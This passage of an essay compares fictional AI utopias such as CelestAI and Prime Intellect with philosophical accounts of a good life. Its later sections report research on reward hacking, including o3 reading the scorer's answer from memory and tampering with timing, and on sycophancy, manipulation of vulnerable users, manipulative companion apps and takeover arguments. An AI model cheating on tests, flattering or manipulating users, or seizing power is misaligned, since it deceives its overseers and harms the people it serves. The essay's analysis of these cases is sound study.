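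He also thinks the machine should change the background rules that everyone lives under and then let people make their own way, instead of arranging each person's life event by event. He would prefer that the machine not be a person. In his view, humans who live alongside vastly superior characters stop being the main characters in their own lives. He makes this complaint about the Culture, a society run by superintelligent Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels. He also thinks designers shouldn't create new people without a great deal of thought, since nobody can fairly undo it.

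Equestria does well on challenge and novelty. A pony who wants to study magic can do so for centuries, and CelestAI has every reason to keep the lessons interesting. But Equestria does badly on almost all of Yudkowsky's standards for the machine's role. CelestAI plans each shard around its owner, creates people by the billion, removes boredom on request and is the most impressive character anybody meets. Princess Luna's lover is a superior intelligence, which is the sort of overshadowing Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

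Prime Intellect's faults are nearly the opposite of CelestAI's. It gives everybody the same rules and mostly leaves them alone, so people in Cyberspace control their own lives much more than ponies do. But it abolishes drudgery and puts nothing in its place. It also provides wireheading to anyone who asks, although Yudkowsky warns that some options are so tempting and so harmful that merely offering them can hurt people. Williams, who thinks happiness comes from growth and loss, would probably object to both worlds. But a careful designer could combine Prime Intellect's restraint with CelestAI's skill at inventing things to do.

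### Bostrom's Deep Utopia

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom supposes that the development of AI has gone well and asks what people would then have to live for. He distinguishes a world where nobody needs to work from one where nobody needs to make any effort. In the first, people still have reason to exercise to get fit, study to learn and look after their own children. In the second, a machine could give them fitness or knowledge directly and would be a better parent than they are. People there can also reshape their own minds, so a person who feels bored or useless can have the feeling removed.

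Cyberspace and Equestria both belong to the second kind. Bostrom thinks such a life could still contain a good deal, and he builds up his defence of it in layers:

- **Pleasure.** People could feel wonderful all the time.
- **Rich experience.** They could take pleasure in beauty, understanding and other things that deserve it.
- **Activity for its own sake.** They could be active instead of just taking things in.
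- **Artificial purpose.** They could set themselves goals that require their own effort, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole.
- **Ties to other people and to traditions.** Somebody else may want a thing done by one particular person, and then no machine can do it instead.

Williams's wireheads have only pleasure. The Death Jockeys have created an artificial purpose for themselves through their contracts. Lawrence's Task is an even better example of artificial purpose, because it absorbs Caroline without hurting anybody else. A good life by Bostrom's account is therefore possible in Cyberspace, but its inhabitants have to build it with very little help, and many evidently don't know how.

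CelestAI supplies the first four layers to nearly everyone. Bostrom would still ask whether her ponies' lives are interesting or only feel interesting, because he distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which technology could abolish, from actual monotony. If a pony had her boredom removed and spent ten thousand years at the same picnic, her life would be monotonous even though it never felt that way to her.

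CelestAI serves emigrants worst in their ties to other people, because she gives them separate shards filled with ponies made to suit each one. If David wants coffee made by his old friend James, a better cup from somebody else won't do. CelestAI could put a perfect imitation of James behind the counter, and David would enjoy the coffee just as much, but he still wouldn't have got what he wanted.

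## How the stories' machines compare with AI systems built since

On 13 November 2023, eleven years after *Friendship is Optimal* came out, Iceman reminded readers that it was speculative fiction and a product of its time. He recalls in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* that when he wrote the story, people expected an AI to think symbolically and maximise a utility function. They thought somebody would write a "Seed AI" that improved its own source code, and would probably get the utility function wrong because human values are complicated. Hanna's project in the story follows this plan closely.

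Iceman criticises his own story because neither GPT nor image-generating diffusion models contain an "argmax operation over a utility function". An argmax returns the option with the highest score, and CelestAI performs one whenever she picks a plan. A language model also scores options, but its options are possible next words, and it scores them by how likely each is to come next, not by how good the world would be afterwards. Iceman thinks GPT-4 has a good grasp of what people want, and that alignment looks easier than theorists used to expect. He refers readers to Quintin Pope's post *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* for a fuller technical argument.

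### Where a language model's aims come from

Hanna gives CelestAI a one-sentence goal, which amounts to a score for every plan CelestAI could follow. Language model developers never write down such a score. They first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Then people rate its answers, or another AI system rates them against written principles, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. For tasks such as programming, software often checks the result and supplies the rating.

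The later stages of training do maximise a score, but the training software does this by adjusting the model, and the finished model has whatever aims the process happened to produce. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about the next few years of AI, considers what a future model called Agent-3 might pursue. It could pursue the goals its developers wrote down, an unintended version of those goals, high scores for their own sake, or things that merely went along with high scores in training, such as knowledge or power.

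Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If training with this penalty works perfectly, the result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(rating ÷ β)

A large β means a strong penalty and so a small change. The method closely resembles Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, which also starts with ordinary probabilities and multiplies some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a frank answer nine times in ten and a flattering one the tenth time, and that raters score the flattering answer one point higher. With β at 1, flattery rises from 10% to about 23% of answers. With β at 0.25, it rises to about 86%, so the model usually flatters people because raters slightly preferred it, although nobody told the model to do so.

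Some evidence suggests that the finished models aren't maximisers in CelestAI's sense. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* cites what researchers have learned about how these systems work internally, beginning with how a language model turns each word into a list of numbers. Its author thinks many very high estimates of extinction risk date from a time when people could hardly imagine an advanced AI that wasn't a paperclip maximiser, but accepts that people might lose control of AI for other reasons.

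*Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* describes an earlier expectation that language models might have a central utility function, or might find human ethics strange and hard to paraphrase, and reports seeing neither so far. Models did not learn ethics later than they learned chemistry or train timetables. This is evidence about current models in the situations where people have observed them.

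### The burning building again

A current language model, asked how to get an elderly mother out of a burning building, will suggest calling the fire brigade rather than blowing up the gas main to throw her clear. Yudkowsky argued that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality, and this may still be true in one sense. But a model trained on a vast amount of human writing already contains a detailed account of morality, so a short instruction to behave ethically can refer to that account without spelling it out. Developers can add detail where they think the model might go wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is many thousands of words long and gives reasons for much of its guidance.

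This makes the early part of Williams's novel look dated. Prime Intellect uses a nurse as its standard of health and mistakes the effects of old age for injuries, which a model trained on medical textbooks wouldn't do. The change makes less difference to Iceman's story, because CelestAI perfectly understood "human values", a short phrase that Hanna also used to refer to something enormous. The problems came from the words after that phrase and from the narrow wording of Hanna's limits.

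Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, expects literal misreadings of goals to return. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that researchers who work on language models now dismiss or even mock the "literal genie" failures that people worried about in the 2010s. He thinks the next kind of AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, trying things and repeating what earned a reward. Programmers write reward functions in code, and they can measure a mother's distance from a burning building much more easily than they can recognise whether she is safe and not terrified. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes calls language models "profoundly different" from the brain-like systems he is worried about, so their good behaviour doesn't reassure him.

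Pope doubts that such a change is coming. He lists many alternatives that researchers have tried, including training methods inspired by biological neurons and models that rewrite their own training data, and says most don't work very well. He argues that the advances that do work usually fit with existing alignment methods. If he is right, the models of 2026 are a fair guide to later ones. But developers already use code to score programming tasks, so some of Byrnes's predictions can be checked now.

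### Passing the test without doing the work

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task didn't intend. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer the software had already computed, and returned that. It also interfered with the software's timing.

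METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on a set of AI research tasks but in under 1% on a broader set, apparently because o3 could see exactly how METR would score it on the research tasks. After o3 had cheated, METR asked it whether it had done what the user intended, and it answered no all ten times. o3 could identify that cheating wasn't what the user meant, but it had cheated anyway. Iceman said that systems of this kind looked nothing like CelestAI.

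In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini made cheating easier to count by changing the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An honest solution fails these tests, so every pass is a sign of cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

The problem has since become serious enough to spoil measurements of what models can do. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it couldn't give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks. Counting the cheated runs as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, but counting them as failures could understate its ability, since it might have been able to finish some of those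 tasks honestly.

CelestAI does much the same when she gets Lars drunk to obtain his consent. But she does it as part of a plan that spans centuries, whereas o3 may only have learned tricks that worked in training. People discussing *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, another essay on reinforcement learning, disagree about whether training more capable systems might produce a machine that deliberately seeks reward or only a set of habits that reward has strengthened. One commenter expects developers to keep fixing the problems they find, until the machine behaves well in every case they test but fails in a more extreme one. A machine with only such habits would be less alarming than CelestAI, but it could still do a lot of damage if people trusted it to run a hospital.

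### Approval as a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and a trial group of users seemed to like it.

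Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues studied flattery more systematically in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They tested 11 leading models, which endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

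A company that trains its model on such ratings will therefore tend to get more flattery, and its customers will report that the product has improved. CelestAI wouldn't make this mistake, because she cares about people's values and can see that a man who values his marriage needs to apologise. An approval-trained model is closer to the machine in Yudkowsky's dialogue that plans to rewire its programmer until he is satisfied with it, though so far the model can only flatter people.

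In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied what might happen if developers rewarded approval more directly. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom would respond well to harmful or manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. A developer who checked a sample of ordinary conversations could easily miss this. Iceman thought CelestAI ought to speak differently to each person, and this fairly simple training method produced a crude form of that skill without anyone asking for it. However, the users were simulated, and companies don't normally train models on raw approval alone.

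### Companions

Butterscotch charms David long before he can emigrate, and many people now have a relationship of roughly this kind. *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (Helton, 2026) describes a woman, Ayrin, who fell in love with her ChatGPT "boyfriend", and reports that 20% of high school students have used AI romantically or know someone who has. The share who have done so themselves is probably much smaller, since a whole class could know the same student. Replika sells its product as an "AI best friend".

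Christian (2025) points out in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* that machines were caregivers in some of the earliest science fiction about living with them. He thinks advances in AI and changes in the population are making such machines seem possible and necessary. Williamson's humanoids are an obvious warning about them, but a lonely person who can't find company may reasonably want to take the risk.

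In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. They tracked some users for a week, which is long enough to show that the relief can recur but too short to show much about a friendship that lasts for years.

Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu and colleagues ran a longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use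 it, so the trial can't establish whether heavy use made them lonely or loneliness made them heavy users. Síofra's first readers had the same difficulty telling cause from effect when they read about her kitchen full of ramen.

CelestAI tells Síofra to go to bed. Real companion apps often do the opposite. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. About four in ten replies tried to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six apps did none of this. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves.

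John David Pressman warns in *Varieties of doom* that if deep learning eventually produces a machine that paints, composes and governs better than anyone, people may feel painfully inferior even if it is generous to them. They may also be lonely, because their friends would rather spend time with the machine. He calls *Friendship is Optimal* "quasi-utopian" and notes that CelestAI deals with this loneliness by inventing a circle of friends for each person. Companion apps offer a very crude version of her solution. Users can still leave, and their human friends still exist, but each friend who prefers a chatbot makes it a little harder for the others to find company.

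### How likely is a CelestAI?

Some of Iceman's readers argue that a real superintelligence is more likely to resemble CelestAI than a paperclip maximiser, because many companies want a machine that satisfies their customers and hardly anybody wants one that fills the world with paperclips. They add that language models learn from the internet, which contains far more writing about My Little Pony than about paperclip maximisers. Other readers would welcome CelestAI but think the most likely outcome is worse. The first argument is about what people will try to build, but they may not get what they intend, as Sledge and Lawrence didn't when they tried to protect people.

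More hopeful observers think a trained machine could do much better than CelestAI. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* describes somebody who used to fear that AI would destroy humanity and changed his mind in 2025 and 2026. He now thinks the most efficient way for a machine to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. He also thinks current models have picked up a general idea of what is good, and would therefore become better still if they improved themselves. The reward hacking results count against this view, since o3 did the wrong thing even though it could recognise it as wrong. They don't refute it, because a model can have mostly good aims and a habit of cheating on programming tests.

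Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky on why superintelligence would kill everyone, thinks even partial success is too much to hope for. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he compares AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes. People do care about children, which looks fairly close to the "goal" of evolution, but they also use contraception, and few would want the universe filled with copies of their DNA. A machine could similarly pursue friendship and fun alongside stranger aims. Soares argues that the best outcome by a given standard is often extreme, and that concepts which agree in ordinary cases differ in extreme ones. A machine might therefore keep whatever scored well under its idea of friendship and discard the people. Iceman's story is more optimistic, since CelestAI's idea of satisfying somebody's values still includes keeping a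 recognisable version of him.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He thinks that if AI took over, it would have about an even chance of killing billions of people. But he disputes that a machine would care too little about humans to spare them. People give some weight to the wishes of other creatures, and a machine trained on human behaviour might too. Even a little concern could be enough, because the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and a machine that controlled all of them could leave people the Sun and lose less than a hundred-billionth of its resources.

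This argument works better for a machine that is mostly indifferent to people than for one that cares about them deeply but in the wrong way. CelestAI doesn't want to leave anyone alone under the Sun, because she thinks she can do much more for them.

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that AI systems will be dangerous because their motives will be alien. A machine needs extremely good values to run the universe uncorrected, but one that reliably refuses to seize power and accepts correction can have rather odd motives and still be safe. On this view, Hanna's worst mistake was building a machine that nobody could stop, and giving it a goal involving ponies was a smaller one. The difficulty is making sure the machine would still refuse to seize power in situations too dangerous to test.

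Written principles might help with this, but a machine could follow them faithfully to a result that nobody wanted. Suppose its principles require it to respect people's choices, tell the truth and help with any reasonable request. Couples ask it to help them choose among embryos, and it recommends the ones likely to be healthy, thoughtful and easy to get on with. Each couple is free to ignore the advice, but most take it. After three or four generations, the population has become more like the people who are easiest for the machine to satisfy. Nobody has lied or forced anyone, and some readers will think that a kinder and healthier population is a fine result. But no one decided on it, much as no one in Iceman's story decides to abandon the Earth. A principle against changing human nature wouldn't settle the matter, because the machine would have to judge which advice had that effect.

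What people write about AI may also influence how it behaves. Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved badly made a model more likely to choose harmful actions in test scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as a helpful assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers added far more text than the whole Optimalverse contains. Some of Iceman's fans have nevertheless begun posting comments seemingly addressed to future language models, assuring them that CelestAI is more probable than the paperclip maximiser and that humans in her care may stay human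 if they like.
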